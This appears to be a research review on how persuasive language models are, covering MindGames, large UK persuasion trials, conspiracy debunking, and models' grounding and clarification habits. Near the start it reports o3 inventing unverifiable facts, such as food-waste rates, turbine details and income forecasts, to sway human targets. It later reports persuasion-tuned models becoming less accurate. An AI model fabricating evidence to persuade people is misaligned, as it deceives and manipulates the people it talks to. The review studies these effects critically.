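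A persuader can also win by changing what the facts mean to the target. In one dialogue that Moore and colleagues discuss, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This gives someone who likes safety a reason to stop counting strict controls as a benefit, though it adds nothing to the list of effects. The bot would not react to the argument because its values are fixed.

Moore and colleagues think this happened more in Experiment 3, where targets were free to change their minds about what mattered. The gap between the target's choices and the bot's grew from 34 percentage points in Experiment 2 to 41 in Experiment 3 for human persuaders, and from 49 to 54 for o3. The evidence is thin, because o3's five-point increase amounts to about two games out of 41. The survey could also have mismeasured what the targets valued, as the many exclusions suggest. The simulated bot would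 then have used the wrong values, and the gap would have widened even if no target had changed their mind. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to repeat the survey after the conversation.

o3 also told people things that the game never supplied. In a HIDDEN game from Experiment 2 about school meals, o3 was promoting proposal B to a target who preferred A. It said that A's extra options would cause "15-20 % food-waste", which would use up the money A saved. The target replied that A was also good for animals and kept student choice high. o3 then cited studies in which too much choice led children to throw food away, and the target wrote, "True. I'm beginning to change my mind." A few messages later, the target chose B.

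o3 used a claim about food waste, which appears nowhere in the game, to cancel out an advantage of the rival proposal. The target had no way to check the claim and accepted it. In the game about ocean energy, o3 went further and gave the speed of the turbines' rotors, a 2% royalty for local towns and an analysts' forecast of a 12% rise in coastal incomes. It kept supplying details as the target asked for more.

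Such details don't always work. In another game about school meals, o3 claimed that dietitians had helped to draft its proposal, and the target answered that the school had never needed dietitians. A human persuader also went beyond the facts when promoting faster AI development, predicting that public trust would benefit from the progress. The target agreed that this was "very factual".

Moore and colleagues did not count how many games the invented details decided, but related evidence suggests that they could matter. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. If a similar instruction held o3 to the nine facts in MindGames and its success with people fell sharply, much of that success must have depended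 on the invented details.

### Did o3 win by flooding?

Moore and colleagues propose another explanation, that o3 succeeded in Experiment 3 by flooding its targets with information. The table compares how persuaders behaved in HIDDEN.

| Persuader and target | Appeals per game | Disclosures per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and the bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6% |
| o3 and people with assigned values | 0.4 | 4.4 | 51% |
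| o3 and people with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 43% |
| People and the bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| People and people with assigned values | About 2 | 1.9 | 34% |
| People and people with their own values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 37% |

o3 disclosed about twice as many facts as people did in every experiment, and it hardly asked human targets anything. It clearly did what the term "information flooding" describes. Its rate of disclosure was about the same whether it faced the bot or a person, so the large difference in its success must come mainly from the listener. Extra facts can turn the bot to B, but a person can ignore the ones that don't matter and may be impressed by the rest.

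The elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, might explain this. It holds that people take in a persuasive message by one of two routes. On the central route, they examine the arguments. On the peripheral route, which takes less effort, they rely on cues such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many points he makes. A flood of facts could be one such cue. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders may do better than o3 with targets who think carefully, but they have not yet tested this.

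If o3 won by flooding people with information, persuaders who disclosed more should have won more often. The researchers tested this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to success while holding the others constant. The factors were the condition, the type of persuader, the number of distinct facts disclosed and the average message length.

The number of facts did not predict success in either experiment (p = 0.392 in Experiment 2 and p = 0.754 in Experiment 3). In Experiment 2, persuaders who wrote longer messages were less successful (p = 0.012), and their odds of winning were about 60% lower for each standard deviation of added length. The estimate for Experiment 3 was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.127).

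o3's lead also does not seem to come from how much it said, because the lead grew when the regression adjusted for that amount. In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 2, o3's odds of winning were about twice those of a human persuader before the adjustment and about nine times afterwards. The second figure should not be taken literally, because it compares o3 with people who write messages as long as o3's, and o3's messages averaged 254 characters while people's averaged only 88.

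These regressions do not rule out flooding either. A losing persuader has reason to argue longer and bring up more facts, but can stop once the target agrees. Success would then lead to fewer disclosures, which could hide a real benefit from disclosing more. The count also includes only the nine facts in the game, so it omits the rotor speeds and the royalty, which a target would probably experience as part of the flood.

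In one dialogue, a player listed as human writes long, polished messages in a style very close to o3's, with phrases like "Let's lock in Proposal B." That participant may have had help from a chatbot. If others did too, the human scores partly measure what language models can do, which makes it harder to compare humans with o3.

Flooding fairly describes how o3 played, but the experiments don't show that it is why o3 won. Testing this would require controlling how much the model can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, with a much larger set of ordinary persuasive conversations. They found that human experts could match an AI after coaching, once the AI had to write at human speed and length.

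## Does AI persuasion in general depend on information or on tailoring?

o3 flooded its human targets with facts and often won, but it played too few games to show whether the flood was the reason. Other researchers have studied persuasion in conversations with tens of thousands of people, varying what a model knows about its listener and how much it tells him. If models persuade by working out what each person believes and wants, knowing more about the listener should help them a great deal. If they persuade by supplying arguments, success should rise with the amount and quality of the information, and personal details should add little.

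These predictions partly overlap, because a speaker can use knowledge of the listener to choose which information to give. Anna and Ben both mentioned the noise measurements, but only Anna chose them because of what her friend had told her. Evidence that facts persuade people therefore doesn't show whether the speaker chose those facts to suit the listener.

### What counts as tailoring

Researchers use "tailoring" and "personalization" for different things. Suppose a campaigner wants to persuade a man who lives on the planned tram route. She may know from a profile that he is 58 and owns his home, and so talk about house prices. Or he may complain that trams are noisy, and she answers with noise measurements. Or he may mention only that he works nights, and she works out that he is worried about sleeping during the day and probably hasn't heard about the quieter track planned for his street.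 In this last case, she has inferred a desire and a gap in his knowledge that he never stated.

She needs the ability at issue in this debate only to infer what he has left unsaid. To use the profile, she only needs to know that homeowners generally care about house prices. To answer his complaint, she has to understand it and know a good reply, but she doesn't have to infer what he thinks because he has already told her. A language model could do both of these with associations from its training text, where homeowners often appear alongside house prices and objections alongside replies.

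### What personal data add

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether personal data makes AI more persuasive, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

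The researchers gave models personal information in three ways. The simplest was to include the person's initial rating and written explanation of it in the model's prompt. They also trained models on successful earlier conversations, together with such explanations and nine personal details, such as age and party. Finally, they trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, to use all this information to choose the most persuasive reply.

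Personal information made a real but very small difference to persuasion. On average, it added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points.

However, the models without personal information could still read whatever the person wrote during the conversation, and someone discussing immigration for nine minutes is likely to reveal much of what he thinks about it. The 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing some of this in advance, but not the benefit of responding to the person or inferring things he didn't say.

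Comparing conversations with written messages comes closer to testing whether responding to people makes a model more persuasive. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Part of this advantage may come from answering people's objections. But a model can also say far more in seven turns than in 200 words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of responding from the effect of saying more.

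For several years, the best-known evidence that personal data matter a great deal came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, on topics such as whether the United States should keep the penny. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these data had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated a human who didn't have them.

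*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reported that GPT-4 without personal data had only a 21.3% advantage over people, which could be due to chance (p = 0.31). A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), concluded that personalization was "crucial" to GPT-4's performance. But this doesn't follow from GPT-4's advantage over people being significant with the data and not significant without them. The conclusion requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without them.

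The paper originally reported that this difference was also significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) traced that figure to a calculation error in *Author Correction*. Demographic data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase (p = 0.07), so the experiment is compatible with both a large benefit from the data and no benefit. Even a large benefit would show only that GPT-4 can use a profile.

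Studies of single messages have also disagreed. Salvi and colleagues describe two. In one, by Sandra Matz and others, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. In the other, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, demographic and political targeting made no significant difference. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that such results may conflict because researchers personalize in different ways, and cites an argument that personality or moral values are more useful than demographics. That is possible, but a personality score is still a profile that someone gives the model.

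### More facts, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some instructions did worse than the basic one, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening and exchanging experiences without judgement). Both methods require attention to the listener, so their weaker results count against the idea that models persuade by understanding people, though the models may also have followed these instructions badly.

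The table compares the gain from personal information with the gains from other changes in the same experiments.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of two Llama models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

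The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from its initial text.

The researchers measured how much information the models supplied by counting checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led to more claims also tended to persuade more people (r = 0.76, though with a very wide margin of error). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

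That leaves more than half of the differences unexplained. For example, the reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or roughly 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because a claim may persuade more in some conversations than in others. The reward model scored each possible reply based on the conversation so far, and it may have been selecting arguments that were better, clearer or more suited to what the person had just said.

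More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but instructions to use facts lowered the figure for the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 12.5 points less accurate overall than the older one. False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Models that try to supply many facts may become less accurate because they run out of true ones that support their case.

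### Why AI beat the debaters

If quantity is what matters, a model should beat even expert human persuaders, because it can write much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 listeners, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised and retitled paper on coached experts. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The persuaders also included canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and the winners of a persuasion tournament that had begun with 1,154 people.

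| Persuader | Effect in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to the debaters' length and speed | About the same as the coached debaters | 4.2 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

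The limits reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in average effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

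An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found too little evidence to conclude that models and people differ in persuasiveness overall. In the new experiments, particular models instructed to supply information were clearly more persuasive than people. The experiments don't show how persuasive the same models would have been if they had found out about their listeners and said less.

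The number of claims also doesn't fully explain how persuasive the debaters were. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 claims, more than twice as many, but only tied with them. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in the full sample, people came out 1.4 points ahead of AI, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The debaters may have persuaded more with each claim by choosing ones that suited the listener, or by presenting them better. However, human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

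The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim may add a little, the number of claims may itself make a case look strong, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that this particular listener finds convincing. In the last case, flooding would be a substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose there are 40 arguments for the tram line, and only one of them would move Anna's friend. A speaker who doesn't know which one it is and picks different arguments at random will find it with probability

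P = number of arguments made / 40.

That is 7.5% with 3 arguments, 30% with 12 and 92.5% with 37. Anna, who has asked her friend what worries him, needs only one. On this account, knowing the listener helps most when a speaker has to be brief, and hardly at all when she can say everything. An experiment could test this by giving personal information to some of the AIs that have to write short messages. If the information helped them much more than it helps AIs that can write at length, then the benefit in the 2025 trials would have been small, at 0.43 points, partly because those models could say so much.

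The AI was also better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI was told to describe what individual donations achieve. Listeners rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

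### Answering a believer's own reasons

Conspiracy beliefs seem like a harder test of whether plain facts can persuade, because many psychologists have thought that such beliefs serve personal or social needs and resist evidence. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A model then argued against it, and belief fell substantially and was still lower two months later. The method involves plenty of tailoring but little inference about what people leave unsaid, because the model replies to reasons they have written down.

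In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, removing one component of these conversations at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conversation | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 | |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | |
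| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | |
| One written message in place of a conversation | | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | | 1.4 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning made a clear difference. Under this ban, the model still told people that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think of those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. These participants had also explained their beliefs beforehand, so the model could respond to each person's feelings, but this achieved little without evidence. When the AI was limited to informing people, it made much less effort than usual to build rapport, and belief fell just as far.

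The other ingredients may still matter somewhat. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the usual effect. The single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, but the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 101%. The ban removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument, so it doesn't show which of them people responded to.

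In these experiments, the amount of information mattered less than one would expect from the political trials. Brief replies had about half as many words as usual and a third fewer claims, but were no less effective. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may be what matters. For example, someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear about the rod that held it out, and other facts about the Apollo programme may add nothing.

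This fits the idea of tailoring by answering what a person has said. When asked what had persuaded them, people whose belief fell most often mentioned facts, logic and replies to their own claims. But the researchers did not compare replies to a person's own reasons with general arguments against the same theory. One way to test this would be to swap replies between two people who believe the moon landing was faked. If one cites the flag and the other cites the radiation around the Earth, each could receive the reply written for the other. Both replies would contain similar amounts of evidence against the theory, so if the swapped replies worked much less well, that would show that matching the evidence to a person's stated reasons matters.

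Even that result would not show that the model infers hidden beliefs. To test this, researchers could ask people to write down all their reasons but show the model only some of them. If the model regularly addressed the unseen reasons, and did so more often than a standard rebuttal of the theory, it would be inferring something about the individual. It would still have to do better than a model that had only learned which reasons usually go together.

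### Listeners who think carefully

These results can also be interpreted using the elaboration likelihood model. In this theory, people take the central route, and examine an argument, only when they have both the motivation and the ability. Otherwise they rely on peripheral cues. A list of facts can persuade by either route, because a careful listener may find that it supports the conclusion, while a less careful one may notice only its length.

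Moore and colleagues predict that people may do better than o3 at persuading careful listeners. They reason that such listeners respond best to arguments that address their own beliefs and values, and that people can use planning theory of mind to construct these arguments. They accept that a rehearsed argument can also convince someone who thinks hard about it, so the prediction doesn't follow from the theory alone.

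Nobody has tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge makes it easier to evaluate an argument, so Moore and colleagues would expect a smaller lead among better-informed listeners. But the AI was still well ahead with those listeners, and they may also have had less to learn from it.

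In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Listeners may have missed false claims because they were persuaded by the peripheral route, or because they listened carefully but had no way to check the facts. A careful listener may follow every step of an argument about nurses' pay and still not know that the figure it starts from is wrong.

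Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if AI relied more on the peripheral route than human persuaders do, its effects should fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. What remained was 14% of the AI's original effect and 5% of the human one. The human figure is very uncertain, but there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

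The conspiracy studies also count against the idea that AI mainly persuades people who don't think. Costello and colleagues looked again at participants from their 2024 study who had completed a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence. People who scored one standard deviation higher changed their minds by 3.7 points more. They filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have affected their answers. The study also had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a human or the AI would have persuaded these people more.

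A direct test would have people and models persuade the same kinds of listeners, and would first give some of them a reason to think carefully, such as having to defend their choice afterwards. It would also need to stop the models from writing more, or faster, than people do. Otherwise a model could persuade careful listeners without knowing anything about them, by writing so much that the text included the argument each of them needed.

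## Do models fit what they say to what a listener knows?

People often ask language models for help, and the model's task is then to tell them what they don't know. If a colleague asks Ruth where this afternoon's meeting is, she might say "in Maria's old office", but she would tell a visitor "second floor, third door on the left". Linguists call this audience design, fitting what one says to what a particular listener knows. If Ruth isn't sure whether someone knew Maria, she can ask. If the answer is yes, they can both rely on that knowledge for the rest of the conversation. Her question is an example of grounding, which is how speakers establish what they both know.

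Ruth could also give everyone the directions she gives the visitor. Her colleagues would hear a few words they didn't need, but they would still find the room. A fixed habit of saying more and assuming little works for most listeners, so a useful answer alone doesn't show that the speaker considered what the listener knew. Stronger evidence would be that she asks only when something is missing, or says less to people who know more.

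### How often models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's replies with people's in recorded conversations, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 read the preceding conversation and wrote its own version of the next message. In one lesson, a student explains that she is the leader of her class. The teacher checks whether she means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

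GPT-4 then labelled the messages for three kinds of grounding. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up asks for more detail, and an acknowledgement signals understanding ("I see"). Each cell of the table gives the share of people's messages first, then the share of GPT-3.5's.

| Kind of grounding | Emotional support | English lessons | Charity appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
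| Acknowledgement | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarification | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5%, but it varies a lot. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to the definition, which counted a message only if it did nothing else. This excluded a model's "I see" when advice followed in the same message, but included a person's "I see" sent on its own.

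These rates show how often a speaker checks, but not whether she does it at the right moments. For that, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two speakers agree about when to check:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This makes κ a useful test for fixed habits. A speaker who asks a follow-up question in every message, or in a random 28% of messages, would have an expected κ of 0, even if her rate matched the human one. The next table gives the results for follow-up questions in emotional support, where the researchers also measured how well people agreed with one another.

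| Speaker | Messages with a follow-up | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 29.4% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 told to ask and acknowledge | 42.3% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 0.11 |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% | 0.18 |
| Mistral after preference training | 16.0% | 0.15 |

GPT-3.5-instruct, which OpenAI trained by an older method, asked questions as often as people did and, to some extent, at the same moments, so its questions depended on what the other person had written.

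Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions also worked better than Shaikh and colleagues suggest. For follow-up questions, its agreement with people (κ) more than doubled, and the margins of error with and without the instruction do not overlap. The instruction did not help with clarifications, where κ was slightly below zero. Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that the model then asked too many questions and that its agreement with people barely improved.

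As preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, went on, Mistral agreed less with people about when to use each of the three kinds of grounding. Only follow-up questions became rarer, although Shaikh and colleagues write that preference training reduces the amount of grounding. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. In a separate set of Llama models, the average rate of grounding did fall, by 7% or 12% depending on the method, but agreement fell by about 40%. Preference training therefore seems to harm the timing of grounding more than its frequency.

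### What happens in real chats

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled logs of people using two chatbot services for their own purposes. The services ran on OpenAI models, which were three times less likely than people to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

These figures compare the model with its user, who has a different role. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, but in a third dataset, where people played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2%. The models' shortage of follow-up questions looks more real, since users asked 15.6 times as many as the models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

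The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Saying more did not prevent misunderstandings. About 23% of users' turns with models were corrections or rewordings, compared with 7% with human assistants. This comparison is rough because the conversations were about different things.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests, some of which call for a question and others for an answer. Seven models responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question and 2% of those that did. A program that always answers would score 100% and 0%, so the models behaved almost exactly like such a program.

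The 2% partly reflects how the benchmark decides which requests need a clarifying question. Shaikh and colleagues trained a forecaster to predict from the opening request how the user would continue, and chose the requests for which it made the most confident correct predictions. This method classes "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, though a good general answer would satisfy many people. Other requests clearly need one, such as a block of code with no instructions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% overall when a version of the forecaster determined when it should ask. But then the language model wasn't making that decision, and the program that did was closely related to the one used to select the test requests.

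Newer models differ more from one another. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions, and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

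A model that asks more questions is not necessarily better at noticing missing information. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the incomplete tasks, used a language model to judge the questions. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. GPT-5.2 may therefore have both a stronger habit of asking and some sense of when to ask. A model could also notice missing information but have a weak habit of asking, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

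### Answering before the user has finished

A model can also wait for details, because users often supply them gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on this by splitting complete instructions across several messages. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get three hours, but the right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

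Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the tested models also received the original instruction all at once, or all the pieces in one list. The table gives the scores of o3, the model from the second MindGames study, on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in a list | One piece at a time |
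|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Querying a database | 92.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% |
| Calling software tools | 89.8% | 91.5% | 60.2% |
| Arithmetic problems | 81.6% | 80.0% | 63.1% |

Across all the models and tasks, performance dropped by 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. It hardly changed when they arrived together in a list, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Conversation doesn't lower performance in itself either. Two models translated a document about as well in instalments as all at once, presumably because a new pair of sentences doesn't change how the earlier ones should be translated.

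Models often answered too soon. On the database and tool tasks, they mostly attempted an answer in their first reply. On programming and arithmetic, the timing varied. Conversations averaged a final score of 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The models determined when to answer, so conversations with early and late attempts may have differed in other ways. But all 15 models scored higher with the latest attempts than with the earliest.

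A second problem is that models held on to their early guesses. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it had scored 93.0% with the original instruction, so nearly half of the loss remained. Laban and colleagues also found that programs and database queries grew longer with each attempt, which suggests that models were adding to their old answers when they should have replaced them.

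This is weak evidence about whether a model understands its user. Noticing that the first question about Jay contains no numbers doesn't require a theory of mind. A model that followed a rule to wait until a turn added no new information before answering might do very well in these conversations without understanding the user any better. Some models also produced good questions. In early trials, these were often about particular pieces of the instruction, so Laban and colleagues had to design the simulated user to choose its next piece in response.

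Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test with newer models and put the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 still fell from about 91% to 48.5%. They argue that answering early is often a rational guess. If most people who ask for a script want Python, a model that writes Python will usually satisfy them sooner than one that asks. Whether to ask depends on a comparison:

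ask if (probability that the guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of asking)

A model with a fixed habit could use the same probability for every user, while one that fits its answers to its listener would revise that probability after learning, say, that the user works on websites. Liu and colleagues believe that models mostly assume an average user, and that making them larger cannot help because the conversation lacks information about what the particular user wants.

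That may be true of many real chats, but Liu and colleagues' own experiment suggests otherwise. By the end of each test conversation, the simulated user has given every necessary detail, unless the model has already solved the problem. When a language model rewrote the conversation as a single request before it was answered, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriter followed rules that another model had drawn from earlier failures, such as collecting the user's figures and ignoring the assistant's guesses. Those rules would suit nearly any user, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users behaved much alike. The improvement therefore shows that models can recover what a user has said when told to look for it, but not that they can learn how one individual differs from another.

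### Shorter names for familiar things

Asking and waiting help a speaker who knows too little. Speakers also say less as they come to share more knowledge with a listener, which psychologists study with reference games. The speaker and the listener see the same set of pictures, and the speaker describes one so that the listener can pick it out. When the same pictures come up again with the same partner, people use fewer and fewer words. Players of the puzzle game Portal 2 do this too. In one exchange in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025), a player refers to the game's portals by colour alone.

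These shortened names are specific to the pair who made them. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes games in which a new listener takes over after six rounds, and people do not simply carry the short names over to the new listener. This is a good test of audience design, because a speaker who had only grown used to a picture would keep using its short name.

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) used repeated reference games to test models that handle both images and text. The Portal study cites it as evidence that models struggle to form and use shared names in the way people expect. A speaker who never shortens her descriptions is over-describing by the later rounds, even if her first description was exactly right. The habit of saying more and assuming little would produce this pattern. Over-describing seldom leads the listener to pick the wrong picture, so a test that scores only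 the listener's choice would miss it.

Researchers have tried to teach models to shorten their descriptions over repeated rounds. One prompt in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) gives examples of "the ceramic vase with floral patterns" being shortened in steps to "the ceramic". A model could imitate such examples by following another fixed habit, using fewer words in each round. To test for this, an experimenter could bring in a new listener or have the old one pick the wrong picture. A model that tracks what its listener knows should then return to a longer description, while one that only counts rounds would keep shortening.

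### Teaching someone whose mistake is unknown

A teacher has to fit what she says to what the learner wrongly believes, which the learner cannot simply tell her. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) turns this into a problem that researchers can test with simulated students as well as human ones. The teacher shows the student worked examples, and the student becomes more or less confident in each of the rules that might explain them. For a student who follows Bayes' rule,

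P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule).

The first term on the right is what the student believed beforehand, and the teacher doesn't know it.

Leo and Mia are two invented students learning to add fractions. Leo gives 80% probability to a rule that adds the numerators and adds the denominators, while Mia gives 80% to one that adds the numerators and keeps the larger denominator. Each gives 10% to the other's rule and 10% to the correct one. The table shows how confident each would be in the correct rule after one example.

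| Example | Leo | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 | 50% | 11% |
| 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 100% | 100% |

The first example contradicts Leo's rule, which gives 3/10, but agrees with Mia's, so it barely helps Mia. The second example contradicts both wrong rules, so a teacher who always uses it, or who shows every example she has, will succeed with both students without needing to find out what either of them thinks.

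A fair test of adaptation therefore has to limit the number of examples and include misconceptions that no single example can correct. The teacher would then have to set a problem and work out the student's misconception from the answer. Given 1/2 + 1/3, for example, Leo would answer 2/5 and Mia would answer 2/3. A model could still pass by association if its training text contains both mistakes and their corrections, so rules invented by the researchers would be better.

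### When one model writes both sides

Researchers also use language models to simulate conversations between people. Often a single model writes both parts, and the two speakers can seem to understand each other well. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with one in which each speaker has information the other cannot see. Models did better when one model had all the information, and struggled when it was divided between the speakers.

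In a simulated sale, the buyer might be willing to pay up to £80 and the seller to accept £60. A model that writes both parts can have the seller propose £70 straight away and the buyer agree. The model knew both limits, so the seller only appears to have judged the buyer well. If separate models play the two parts, the seller has to ask questions or try out a price and watch the reaction. REVEALED and HIDDEN in MindGames differ in the same way, though in the sale the two sides may want to cooperate.

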